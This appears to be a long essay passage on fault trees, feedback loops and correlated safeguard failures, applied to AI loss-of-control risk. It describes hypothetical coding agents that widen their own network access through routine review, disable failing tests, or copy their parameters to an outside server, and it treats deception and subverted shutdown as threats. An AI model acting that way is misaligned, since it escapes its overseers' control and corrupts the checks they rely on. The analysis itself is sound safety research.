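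The rules for drawing a tree use these classes. For every box, the analyst asks whether the fault could consist of a component failure. If so, the analyst adds an OR gate and looks for faults of all three classes. If not, the analyst looks for immediate causes elsewhere in the system. Under a further rule, called No Miracles, if a component's normal functioning would pass a dangerous sequence along, the analyst must assume that it functions normally and may not count on a chance failure to interrupt the sequence. The rule is needed because working components can also carry an accident forward.

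However, some of the handbook's wording supports Leveson. Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to build the tree step by step until it reaches component failures, at which point it is complete. They also suggest the word "failure" for any basic input that the analyst does not break down further. Someone who learned the method from those passages would treat a command fault as a step toward the real cause, and would expect that cause to be something that broke or someone who made a mistake. In the drawbridge example the search ends at the attendant, and in the warhead example at an upstream device, but in the reactor example it leads back to a computer that met its requirements.

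### The reactor as a fault tree

Suppose the top event is "the reactor overheats". The accident needs five basic events:

- C: catalyst is in the reactor
- W: the water flow is still low at that point, because the computer raises it only afterwards
- S: a fault signal reaches the computer before the flow is high enough
- R: the requirements tell the computer to hold every control after any fault signal
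- N: no person or separate device raises the flow in time

With a dot for AND, as before, the branch for this accident is:

Water stays low = W · S · R

Reactor overheats = C · N · (Water stays low) = C · W · S · R · N

This is a single minimal cut set with five members, and none of them has to be a component failure. C and W occur in every normal batch. Vesely and colleagues provide a house-shaped symbol for events that analysts expect to occur and that are not faults. S could come from a broken sensor or an accurate warning. R is a sentence in a requirements document. N means only that the plant had no further protection that acted in time. The order of events also matters, and the wording of W and S specifies it, following the handbook's rule that every box should state what the fault is and when it occurs.

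A complete tree would put this branch under an OR gate beside branches for component failures, such as a stuck water valve or a burst pipe. Those other branches would not make this one harder to draw.

The tree is also useful once somebody has drawn it, because removing any of the five events blocks this route to overheating. Engineers could remove W by raising the water flow before adding catalyst, R by exempting the cooling water from the freeze, or N by installing a separate temperature sensor that opens the water valve. Removing S would be much harder, because it would mean preventing every possible fault signal during the interval. These are changes to the system's design, which is where Leveson wants engineers to look. The defenders are right that a fault tree can represent an accident of this kind and point to sensible remedies.

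### Drawing an accident and thinking of it

That tree was easy to draw because the accident had already happened. An analyst working beforehand would have had the handbook's rules and a description of the plant.

The analyst starts from overheating and looks for its immediate cause, which is too little cooling for the heat of the reaction. One cause of that is a low water flow while catalyst is in the reactor. A component failure could produce the low flow, so the rules require the analyst to consider all three classes of fault: the water valve might stick, it might freeze in weather colder than its makers allowed for, or it might be responding to a wrong command. Checking the last possibility requires examining the computer, and the method deserves credit for leading the analyst that far.

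The next step is difficult. The analyst can write "computer does not command enough water" and list hardware breakdowns and programming errors beneath it, but that only expands the "Software Fails" box. To write S and R instead, the analyst would have to consider what the rule about alarms does just after the catalyst is added. The rule looks like a precaution, does not mention cooling, and was triggered by a signal from a gearbox. The handbook's instructions lead the analyst to the computer, but they do not include checking whether a correct response to one problem would be dangerous at a particular moment in another process.

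Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree can succeed only if the analyst understands the system clearly and completely. This is good advice, but it is also a major concession, because an analyst who understood the reactor completely would have known about the hazard before drawing the tree.

NASA's handbook acknowledges this limit. It describes fault trees as deductive, because analysts use them to work out how a given state of the system could come about. It recommends inductive methods for finding out which states are possible. With these, analysts start from a condition and ask "What happens if...?" The handbook says inductive methods are particularly important for developing accident scenarios and making sure the set is complete. Defenders of fault trees can therefore say that the trees were never meant to discover possible states, and that Leveson is criticising them for not doing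 what other methods used alongside them are meant to do.

This moves the problem to the companion analyses. In the NASA handbook, an inductive analysis generally assumes that a component has failed and then traces the effects. One example table, for a pair of amplifiers, has rows for open circuits, short circuits and other failures, but no row for an amplifier that works. A similar table for the reactor would probably list low gearbox oil and give its effect as the alarm sounding and the controls holding, which would have reassured anyone reading it. The danger appears only if somebody asks what low gearbox oil would lead to at each stage of a batch.

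Analysts who use Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, come closer to asking that question. They list the commands that each controller can give and ask when each would be unsafe. "Hold the water flow" is plainly unsafe just after the catalyst goes in. STPA therefore makes them more likely to find this hazard, but they can still miss it if they don't think of holding as a command, since it consists of changing nothing.

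### Whether fault trees presuppose component failure

People who apply Leveson's ideas to AI sometimes overlook the difference between representing an accident and discovering it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied what could go wrong when an AI company uses its own coding agent internally. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered fault trees but chose STPA and two other systems methods instead. They say that fault trees, event trees and a related method assume accidents come from component failure, and so miss hazards that arise from interactions. They add that these methods assume a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have.

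The claim about component failure is too strong as a statement about what a fault tree can contain. Beauregard's messengers and the reactor tree are counterexamples. Event trees are not restricted to failures either. NASA's example of an accident sequence includes one safeguard that works and one that fails.

The claim is much more plausible as a description of how people use the methods, given the handbook's advice on where to stop and the "Software Fails" boxes in many real trees. Carlucci and colleagues would have good support for saying that fault-tree practice steers analysts toward failures. Their study cannot establish even this weaker claim for AI, because they rejected the method on general grounds and did not build a fault tree of the coding agent to compare with their other results.

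The objection about triggering events applies to event trees, which need an initiating event, but not to fault trees, whose inputs can all be standing conditions, such as the possibility of takeoff in ASI-PATH. Gradual change does cause trouble for a fault tree's top event, which must either happen or not happen. NASA's handbook says that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model because they vary continuously. An analyst who makes "loss of control" the top event must first decide how much control people would have to lose for it to count.

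### A model tested alone

An AI model is a component of the system in which people use it. Evaluators measure its capabilities by setting it tasks and its dispositions by watching what it tends to do, and both results hold for the test conditions. Like Leveson's statement about the reliability of a valve, these results can be accurate and useful without showing whether a deployment is safe, because tools, other agents and human staff may supply what the model lacks.

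Carlucci and colleagues describe a setting in which this could happen. They assembled it from public documents and do not claim that it matches any particular company. A developer gives the agent a task, and the agent writes code and an explanation. The developer submits the code as a pull request, a proposal to change the company's shared code. Automated checks run, and a human reviewer decides whether to accept the change. A monitoring system examines the agent's work only after the session ends, so its warning may come too late to affect that decision.

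Now suppose, going beyond the paper, that evaluators want to know whether the agent could widen its own internet access. They give it tools and a copy of the company's systems, but no human colleagues. The agent cannot approve a change to the access rules itself, so every attempt they request fails, and it makes no attempts unprompted. The evaluators record that the model lacks both the capability to widen its access and the disposition to seek more.

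Later, a developer asks the deployed agent to fix a nightly job that fails because it cannot download a file. The agent proposes a rule that lets its own working environment reach many more addresses, and truthfully explains that the job will then run. The developer submits the change, which passes the automated checks because the job runs. Company policy requires the reviewer to check whether a change works and matches its description, and the reviewer correctly finds that it does. Every later session of the agent has the wider access.

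As in the reactor, everyone followed the rules they had. The agent could not change its own access, but the reviewer could. The agent also had no tendency to seek access, but the developer's request gave it a reason to propose the change. Both test results were correct about the agent, but it would be a mistake to enter them on a list of prerequisites as if they described the whole company.

A fault tree can show where that mistake lies. Let K stand for "the agent's access widens", and list the ways in which this could happen:

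K = M + T + A + H

M means that the model makes the change unaided, T that one of its tools makes it, A that another agent does, and H that human staff do. The plus signs are OR gates. The evaluators have good evidence against M, but the threat scenario requires only K. An analyst who lists M instead of K leaves out T, A and H, and would wrongly conclude that a necessary condition was missing.

The remedy is to word each entry as a statement about the deployed system and treat tests of the model as evidence on one branch beneath it. These entries are harder to check, because evaluators can run the same tests on every new model but cannot easily reproduce a company's permissions, habits and staff. Giving the model tools during a test helps with T, and letting several agents work together helps with A. H is the hardest to cover, and Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of capabilities and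 dispositions would not have revealed the organisational problems they found.

The example is modest, since wider internet access is a long way from an AI takeover. It also depends on other people supplying abilities more than aims. Staff routinely lend an agent their permissions, skills and access to machines without any bad intent. But a sustained attempt to take control requires some person or AI system to keep pursuing it through many steps. Another agent or a malicious employee could supply that aim, but colleagues just doing their jobs are unlikely to. So the rest of the system can probably make up for a missing capability more easily than a missing disposition, at least in scenarios that require deliberate pursuit.

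## Feedback loops in a diagram that allows none

In the reactor tree and the tree for an agent's internet access, causes run one way, from the basic events up to the outcome. In many real systems, some conditions help cause each other. An analyst cannot draw such a loop directly in a fault tree. So Leveson's complaint that event-based methods are linear is about what the diagram can represent, not just what analysts think of.

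*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) defines a fault tree as a rooted directed acyclic graph. Because the graph is acyclic, no gate can be one of its own causes, even indirectly, though two gates can share an input.

### Two systems that need each other

In *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, Yang, Han and Jin describe a common case from nuclear plants, in which the service water system and the electric power supply support each other. PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is the industry's name for risk calculations built on fault trees and event trees.

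In the simplest version neither system has a backup. Let A mean "no power" and B "no service water". Let a be a fault inside the power supply and b a fault inside the water system. With a plus sign for OR, as before:

A = a + B

B = b + A

If a or b occurs, both the power and the water fail. If neither occurs, the two lines reduce to A = B and B = A, which is a problem because "both working" and "both failed" each satisfy them.

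Analysts normally evaluate a fault tree from the bottom up, working out each gate once they know its inputs. Here each gate is an input to the other, so neither can be worked out first. Substituting one equation into the other gives A = a + b + A, and further substitution never removes A from the right-hand side, so the analyst cannot get a list of minimal cut sets.

Both solutions describe possible states of a real plant. While power and water are running, each keeps the other going. If both are down, they can stay down even after engineers repair every part, because the pumps have no electricity and the power supply has no cooling. The plant's history determines which state it is in, but the equations don't include that history.

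### Choosing the smallest solution

The usual remedy is to take the solution with the fewest failures. The analyst first assumes that everything works, then enters the basic events and updates each line until nothing changes. Both systems fail if either a or b occurs, and otherwise both keep working. A and B therefore each equal a + b, an ordinary OR gate without a loop.

Jung, Yang and Ha (2005), in *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis*, justify this step from the definition of a cut set. Any loop through a system X reduces to X = p + q · X, where p stands for the combinations of events that are enough to make X fail, and q for those that make X fail only if it has failed already. A cut set has to be enough to produce the event, and the combinations in q are not, since with q alone X could be either working or failed. Jung, Yang and Ha therefore drop q, leaving X = p.

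This reasoning is valid, but it assumes the answer must be a list of sufficient causes. If a failure persists only because it has already begun, none of the faults present at that moment explains it, so the method leaves the failure out.

Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, offers a proof that the smallest solution is correct under three conditions: everything starts in working order, nobody repairs a basic fault, and the tree uses only AND and OR gates. Under these conditions, failures can only spread, and they have to start from some combination of basic faults that is sufficient without the loop.

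He also shows what goes wrong when repair is possible. In his example A fails if fault Aa occurs, or if B fails while a second fault, Ab, is present. B depends on A in the same way, through a fault called Ba. He compares two histories:

- Aa occurs, then Ab and Ba, and finally somebody repairs Aa. A is still down because B is down, and B is down because A is.
- Aa never occurs. Ab and Ba do, but neither system has failed, so both keep working.

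Both histories end with the same basic faults present, but A has failed in the first and works in the second. The loop-free formula gives "working" for both. Any method that uses only the faults present at the end must get one of the histories wrong.

### Standby and running

Even without repairs, the smallest solution can be wrong if the system was not running at the start. *Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2007) takes two loops from a risk model of Ulchin 3 and 4, a pair of South Korean reactors. Both loops pass through a backup diesel generator.

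In the first, the generator is on standby and needs a signal from a control system to start. The control system runs on a battery or on a supply that the generator feeds. If the battery is dead, the generator cannot power its own start signal, because it is not running. The analyst therefore has to count the generator as failed at the point where the loop returns to it.

The other loop is between the generator and its room's ventilation. The ventilation keeps the room from overheating and runs on the generator's electricity. The generator can start without ventilation and then power it, so the analyst treats the generator as working here, which removes the loop.

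*How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA* (2011), by the same authors, shows how the choice of solution changes the cut sets. For a standby generator, the smallest solution omits one combination, in which manual starting and the internal electricity source both fail. An engineer who always took the smallest solution would have no reason to check that pair.

A household energy system shows the reverse case, in which something keeps working after its original support has gone. Matsuoka (2024), in *Availability Analysis of a Loop Structured System*, studied a fuel cell that needs a motor-driven pump to supply hydrogen. A battery starts the motor, and then the fuel cell powers it. Matsuoka's equation has the fuel cell's output on both sides, so it does not determine the answer. He resolves this by entering the probability that the battery was available when the fuel cell started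 and holding that value fixed afterward. The fuel cell starts four times in his schedule, so the value has to be set again for each start.

The battery is necessary for starting the fuel cell but not for keeping it running. Lists of prerequisites for AI threats should make this distinction but rarely do. Suppose an AI agent needs an employee's password to enter a server, and once inside can issue itself new credentials. Cancelling the password beforehand prevents the break-in, but cancelling it the next day does not end the agent's access.

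### The price of breaking loops by hand

Loops are not rare in large models. Jung and colleagues counted 2,650 in the fault tree for core damage at Ulchin 3 and 4. *Identifying and Resolving Circular Logic in Fault Trees* (2013) reports that breaking every loop in another model required adding or changing about seventy links between the support systems' trees.

For a long time analysts broke these loops manually, by leaving out a dependency they judged to be weak. Yang and colleagues tested the practice on an example with five loops among a plant's support systems. In one correct result, four events together led to core damage: an initial disturbance, the loss of a backup for service water, a hardware failure in the compressed-air system, and the loss of emergency power. The manually altered tree dropped the compressed-air failure, so three events seemed to be enough. It also overstated the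 importance of the backup and understated the importance of the power supply's hardware. A plant that used such results to schedule maintenance could inspect the wrong equipment.

Yang and colleagues describe two alternatives. In one, analysts first assume the systems are independent, then recalculate until the results stop changing. This gives correct cut sets, but every round needs a full calculation and a review. The other is a program that automatically finds and deletes the looping paths. In the test, it gave the same cut sets in a single pass, but someone still has to specify whether a generator was on standby. Jung and colleagues advise correcting loops of that sort manually before running the software.

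This work gives defenders of fault trees some support. When analysts join the separate trees for power, water and air, the loops appear and software can list them. A team that had never thought about mutual dependence would learn of it from the error report. But this works only for dependencies that somebody has already drawn in one of the trees, and analysts normally then remove the loops.

### Copies, order and states

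An analyst can keep the loop by making a copy of each event for every time step. This is called unrolling. For the power and water example, the rule at each step becomes:

No power now = a now + no water one step ago

No water now = b now + no power one step ago

Every line now runs from an earlier copy to a later one, so the diagram has no cycle. Suppose everything works at the start and fault a is present at steps 1 and 2 only. The power fails at step 1, and the water fails at step 2 while the power is still down. By step 3 engineers have repaired a, but both systems stay down indefinitely, each because the other was down a step earlier. The model now includes the state that the smallest solution removed. "Fault a at step 1" is a minimal cut set for having no power at step 3, although the fault has gone by then.

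Unrolling makes the tree larger, since a year in weekly steps needs 52 copies. The step length can also distort the result. If fault a lasts only one step, these equations make the power and the water fail alternately forever, which no real plant would do. The analyst has to choose a step length that matches how quickly one failure causes the other.

Dynamic fault trees add gates for effects that depend on order, including one that makes other parts fail immediately when a trigger occurs. Two parts can trigger each other in these trees. But *One Net Fits All* (2018), which compares the rules that different researchers use for these diagrams, finds that the rules differ on what happens when failures are simultaneous, so two analysts may get different answers from the same diagram. Some trees with cycles also have no valid order of evaluation under the paper's proposed rules if a gate, rather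 than a basic event, can act as the trigger.

A Markov model avoids the problem by listing the states of the whole system and the rate at which it moves from each state to the others. The power and water example needs a state in which both are down although neither has an internal fault, and which only a restart from outside can end. This is easy to write down for two systems, but 20 parts that can each be working or failed already give more than a million states. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) points out that this growth forces analysts to model changes over time only within small modules that do not depend on the rest of the system, and that they lose the logical simplification and the true cut sets that make fault trees useful. The restriction to small modules would be awkward for an AI company, where a loop may run through the model, the staff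 and the shared code.

### Quantities in place of events

Leveson models feedback loops with system dynamics, which tracks quantities that rise and fall. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, uses models made of reinforcing loops, balancing loops and delays. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, a balancing loop counteracts it, and a delay separates a cause from its effect.

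One of their examples is a plant whose equipment keeps breaking down. Managers blame poor maintenance, discipline workers and write more detailed procedures. This may reduce errors at first, which is the balancing loop. But workers who fear punishment hide problems, the problems get worse, and managers respond to the new breakdowns with more discipline. As evidence that people hide problems, Marais and Leveson note that reports of near-collisions tripled when the Federal Aviation Administration gave immunity to pilots who reported them, and fell to a sixth when the agency withdrew it.

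Marais and Leveson acknowledge that non-experts find these models difficult to build. Their own model of an outbreak caused by contaminated water took a long time because they first had to find out which variables and relations mattered. They offer a set of standard loop diagrams, called archetypes, to speed up the work. The arrows in an archetype have plus and minus signs that show the direction of each effect but not its size, so a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether the distrust at the plant will fade or spread.

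Some analysts prefer to extend a familiar diagram, the bow tie. It has a fault tree on the left, the top event in the middle and an event tree on the right, with barriers along the paths. Standard guidance requires the barriers on a path to be independent of one another. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, redraws each barrier as an activity that needs inputs from other activities. It uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to find how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause harm.

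The preprint's main example is the fuel depot at Buncefield in England, where a storage tank overflowed and the fuel exploded in 2005. Several of the barriers depended on one measurement, the level in the tank, and on an operator who watched it. If the operator ignored the early alarms and the last one did not sound, nobody would detect the overflow in time. The redrawn diagram shows this dependence, and an analyst could attach equations to the activities. But the preprint does not work through a case in which a barrier's output feeds back and weakens that barrier, so it lets an analyst draw feedback without showing how to calculate its effect.

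### When an agent's code becomes the standard for its later code

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to their AI coding agent, and one of the patterns they report is a loop of this kind, which they call codebase saturation. Once the company has accepted the agent's code, the agent reads it as context for later tasks. After some months, the agent has written many of the tests and documents that define the company's normal code. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch the bias begin to share it.

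This can happen without deception. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from any company to check whether it does. They also used a language model to suggest patterns, and they advise readers to treat the results as candidates.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what they would need to measure. Let the miss rate be the share of faulty changes that get past both the tests and the reviewer. Assume that it would be 2 percent if the agent had never influenced the tests. Assume also that misses in one cycle, perhaps a month, add to the misses in the next by a factor g, the gain of the loop:

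Next miss rate = 0.02 + g × present miss rate

Starting from zero, the rate develops as follows:

| Cycle | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.319 |
| Long run | 0.04 | 0.20 | no limit |

When g is below 1, the rate settles at 0.02 / (1 − g). When g is 1.1, the rate grows by more each cycle and would pass 100 percent in the nineteenth, so the rule must stop applying before then.

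Suppose an analyst draws a fault tree with a single basic event, "a faulty change passes review", and gives it a probability of 0.02. That is right for the first cycle, but by the tenth it is too low by a factor of 2, 6.5 or 16, depending on g. Careful testing in the first month would have produced exactly this number, so the error does not come from a bad measurement.

An analyst can do better by unrolling the tree into ten copies of the event. Every copy after the first has two alternative causes, an ordinary miss or a miss inherited from the previous cycle. This tree represents the loop, but its results simply match the column of the table for whatever value of g the analyst enters. Without a value for g, the analyst cannot use the tree to determine whether the company has a minor nuisance or a failing safeguard.

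Early measurements would not help much. Suppose engineers plant 500 faults in the third cycle to see how many get through. They should expect about 27 misses if g is 0.9 and 33 if it is 1.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would have to repeat the exercise over many cycles, and the loop might do its damage before they finished. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies report sampled review quality at regular intervals, and somebody could estimate g from that kind of record.

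The gain also determines whether removing the original cause helps. Suppose the developers eliminate the ordinary 2 percent after ten cycles. The miss rate then halves every cycle if g is 0.5, and about every seven cycles if g is 0.9. If g is 1.1, it keeps rising by a tenth each cycle, just as the power and water stayed down after the repair. An effective remedy has to reduce g. One way would be to keep a set of human-written tests that the agent can't read or edit. This would weaken the loop in the company itself, whereas the nuclear analysts' methods only remove it from the diagram.

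### Scenarios reduced to yes or no

To include a gradual process in a fault tree, an analyst has to choose a level, as with loss of control, and a date. "The miss rate exceeds 0.3 by the tenth cycle" is a valid event, and it occurs in only one of the table's three cases, g = 1.1. How much this simplification loses depends on whether anything important changes at the chosen level.

The reduction preserves recursive self-improvement, the loop behind the takeoff in ASI-PATH, fairly well. Suppose the first round of improvement makes AI research 5 percent faster, and each later round adds g times as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 10 percent when g is 0.5 and 50 percent when g is 0.9. When g is 1.1, the gain grows without limit and passes 280 percent by the twentieth round. These numbers are invented too, but they show why people who agree that AI speeds up AI research can still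 disagree completely about whether a takeoff will follow.

A better system may be able to take over parts of the research that its predecessor could not, which is a reason to expect a high gain. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and experiments need computing hardware, which having a clever idea does not immediately make available. Both could keep the gain low.

The most readily available evidence is the share of developers' code that AI systems write, but this measures how much the systems take part in the feedback loop, not how much the loop speeds up research. AI systems could write nearly all the code while scarce hardware, or the need for humans to decide which experiments to run, still limited progress. Better evidence would come from comparing successive generations of systems, with staff and computing power held constant, to see whether each adds more to the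 pace of research than the last.

A tree such as ASI-PATH can include an event for whether a system that can defeat its containment exists by a given date. For some purposes that outcome matters more than the path to it, but the tree does not capture the speed of takeoff. A takeoff that lasts ten days and one that lasts ten years give the same cut set, although people would have far more chance to strengthen containment in the second. The analyst can put fast and slow takeoff on separate branches and give each a different probability that containment fails. Warning time is harder to include. Marais and Leveson observe that exponential growth is slow at first and may escape notice until it is too late to control. One of their archetypes, which describes technology in general, shows advances driving further advances while the understanding of their safety falls further behind.

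**Dispositions that change during deployment** fit less well. A typical list includes the question of whether the system has a dangerous disposition, as if the answer were fixed once the model was trained. Suppose a coding agent switches off a failing test in 2 percent of its sessions. The disabled tests stay in the shared code, and later sessions treat them as the company's normal practice. If the rate follows the same formula with g at 0.9, evaluators who test the agent on clean code will measure a rate of 2 percent, but ten cycles later the rate in the company will be 13 percent. This can happen without any change to the model's parameters, and replacing the model might not help, because the new one would read the same code.

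An entry with a date and a setting, such as "by December the agent disables tests in more than a tenth of its sessions at this company", can represent the change, but one that records only the agent's disposition cannot. The reduction works better when the disposition leads to a single decisive act. If an agent copies its own parameters to an outside server, the event has occurred, however gradually the tendency developed.

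Gradual disempowerment fits the diagram worst. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, that need weakens, and so does the influence people have through means such as voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect these effects to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy.

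In a very simplified form, this has the same structure as the power and water example. Let A mean that people have lost their economic weight, and B that they have lost their political influence. Without influence, people may be unable to secure a share of the income that machines produce, and governments have less reason to listen to people who lack economic weight. A society can sustain itself whether its people have both or neither. People who had neither could not easily undo the original cause, because ordering that change would take the influence they had lost. Real societies also have laws, customs and other sources of influence that may prevent one loss from leading to the other. Porotsky's version of the loop, in which A leads to B only if a further fault is present, is therefore closer to reality than the simplest one.

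An analyst can still write a true-or-false top event for this scenario, such as "by 2060 no national electorate can change its government's policy on AI". But nothing special has to happen in the year it becomes true, and most of the harm may have come earlier. The analyst would also have to estimate a gain for each connection between economy, politics and culture, which would be far harder than estimating the gain for a company's code. For such a scenario, it would be more useful to measure things such as the share of income that people earn from work, or how often governments act against the wishes of their largest companies, and to watch whether a fall in one speeds up a fall in the others.

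## Drift, shared causes and multiplied probabilities

Safeguards can decay without any feedback loop. If the same pressure acts on several of them, they may decay together, which matters to anyone who estimates a risk by multiplying their failure probabilities. Leveson believes that most accidents in complex systems follow a long period of such decay. She takes the idea from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, and both use Bhopal as an example.

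### Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Workers had been washing out pipes, and someone had left out a slip disk, a plate that seals off a pipe during cleaning. Leveson thinks it would be misleading to treat that omission as the first event in a chain, given the state the plant was already in.

The Bhopal plant had many defences against a leak. But Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary, under financial and political pressure, had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance, cut the workforce and changed the rules for replacing workers between shifts. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, stresses that a system gets into such a state through a series of separate decisions, without anyone deciding to move it there. Eventually, almost any small error can cause a major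 loss.

Suppose engineers had drawn a fault tree when the plant opened, with the defences under an AND gate. The tree's logic could have stayed correct for years while its probabilities went out of date. If each of three defences failed one time in 10 at first and three times in 10 after the cuts, the chance of all three failing together would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 27 in 1,000, even with the failures independent on any given day. An analyst who checked only one defence would find it three times as likely to fail and might not realise that all three were 27 times as likely to fail together.

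Leveson claims that if the slip disk had been in place, something else would have triggered the accident. Her evidence is a similar leak a year earlier, which does show that the plant had more than one chance to go wrong. But that leak did not have the same catastrophic consequences, so the evidence supports at most the weaker claim that something else would probably have triggered the accident sooner or later.

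### The pull toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why this kind of decay tends in one direction. He pictures the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid exhaustion, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People constantly vary how they work, so they have many chances to find cheaper and easier methods.

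A company soon notices when it overspends, but someone in a plant with several layers of defence can disable one and see no effect. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on layers maintained by other departments, which may be taking shortcuts of their own. Those making decisions about the *Herald of Free Enterprise* were in this position. Rasmussen says court reports on that accident, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the chemical works at Flixborough in England show organisations migrating toward an accident under cost pressure, rather than independent failures that happened to coincide.

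His evidence comes from court reports on plants that had accidents. Many other plants may have faced the same pressure and stayed safe, so the reports cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. The argument against multiplying failure probabilities does not depend on that frequency. If safeguards tended to decay together in the cases where they all failed, nobody should treat their failures as independent.

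Rasmussen doesn't think drift is inevitable. Safety campaigns counter it, but only while they last. Wider safety margins help less than engineers expect because people adapt and use them up. He thinks the most promising approach is to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he also asks for the preconditions for safe operation to be stated more explicitly. In a fault tree, this would mean writing "fails one time in 10, with monthly maintenance and a full crew" instead of 0.1. Staff would then know that the number no longer applied once the crew had been cut.

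Leveson has similarly proposed recording the assumptions behind a design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. She notes that leaks, a common warning sign in the process industry, would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

### Correlated drift at an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues derive the same pattern for a company that uses its own coding agent, and call it correlated control drift. In their model, the people who set policies and permissions influence four things at once: how developers use the agent, what the agent is allowed to do, how reviewers check its code, and what the monitoring system looks for. All four change over weeks and months, for sensible reasons. Exceptions to the access rules accumulate. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The review requirements stay the same while the number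 of proposed changes grows, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a new model arrives.

All these changes come from the same pressures, such as wanting to get more done and being tired of false alarms, and they all reduce control. Eventually, a problem that gets past one safeguard is likely to get past the others.

Like codebase saturation, this pattern is an inference from their model, not an observation. It is plausible because each decision would be hard to argue against. A monitoring rule that has caught nothing in a year takes up analysts' time and may be useless, but a good rule against a rare event would usually catch nothing in a year either. This is Rasmussen's problem of the invisible boundary again. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the number and age of permission exceptions, which would give a company some idea of how far it had drifted.

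### What a shared condition does to a product

Consider a threat that arises with probability 0.2 and meets three barriers, each of which fails half the time. If the barriers are independent, the threat gets through with probability:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

Now suppose that the company is under heavy pressure half the time. Under pressure each barrier fails with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. Each barrier still fails half the time overall, but the threat now gets through with probability:

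0.2 × (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.073

The risk is almost three times as high, but measuring each barrier separately would not reveal the difference. An evaluator could correctly measure 0.5 for every barrier and still get the total wrong. To find the dependence, the evaluator would have to test the barriers at the same time, under the same conditions, and see whether they fail together.

The gap widens as the company adds barriers of the same kind:

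| Barriers | Independent | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.035 |

Ten independent barriers would reduce the risk to about one five-hundredth of the risk with one barrier, but ten barriers that share a condition reduce it only to about a third. A manager who wanted to reduce the risk further would do better to relieve the pressure than to add an eleventh barrier.

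Barriers can also fail together because their designs share a technical weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which such techniques may fail. It points out that if every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one. Fixing this would take techniques that work in different ways, and better management would not help much. Drift, by contrast, can weaken barriers that have nothing technical in common, because a company could neglect them all in the same busy quarter.

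Dependence can also reduce risk. If the failure of one barrier alerts the staff, and they then strengthen the others, all three will fail together less often than the independent calculation predicts.

### A bow tie for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses a bow tie to estimate the probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats on the left-hand side: recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deception by an AI that only appears to share its developers' aims, an AI that no longer accepts correction, subverted shutdown, and malicious misuse. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers. For deception, the central estimates are:

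0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

The last three numbers are the chances that three barriers fail: training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques meant to work on more capable systems. Adding the products for all six threats gives about 12.4 percent. The preprint's authors also gave every input a range and ran a simulation 1,000 times, drawing new values each time. The median was 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

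That interval is very narrow for such an uncertain subject. The authors state that it depends on treating barriers as independent and threats as mutually exclusive, and they warn that correlated failures could make the risk higher than their estimate.

The assumption about threats matters little, since the central estimates would give 11.8 percent rather than 12.4 if the six threats were independent instead of exclusive. The assumption about barriers matters much more. Alignment techniques appear against three of the threats, as do limits on computing power and model size. Monitoring and international governance each appear against two. These four barriers fill 10 of the 17 places in the diagram. If alignment techniques turn out to be worse than expected, the paths through self-improvement, deception and resistance to correction all become more dangerous.

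The simulation draws its 23 inputs (six threats and 17 barrier entries) independently, which narrows the interval because high and low values largely cancel in a typical run. Drawing one value for each recurring barrier, instead of a new value every time it appears, would widen the interval by only about a fifth. The estimates probably also share errors, which is a larger problem. Most of them come from the same few reports and surveys, and for many entries, according to the preprint's appendix, no source gives the number directly. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment techniques may well be too optimistic about monitoring.

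In the extreme case, where all 23 inputs are too high or too low together, the preprint's own ranges would give a 90 percent interval of roughly 6 to 23 percent, more than five times as wide as the published one. The result also varied widely in one of the preprint's sensitivity tests, from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, when the authors moved only the six starting probabilities together to their lowest or highest values.

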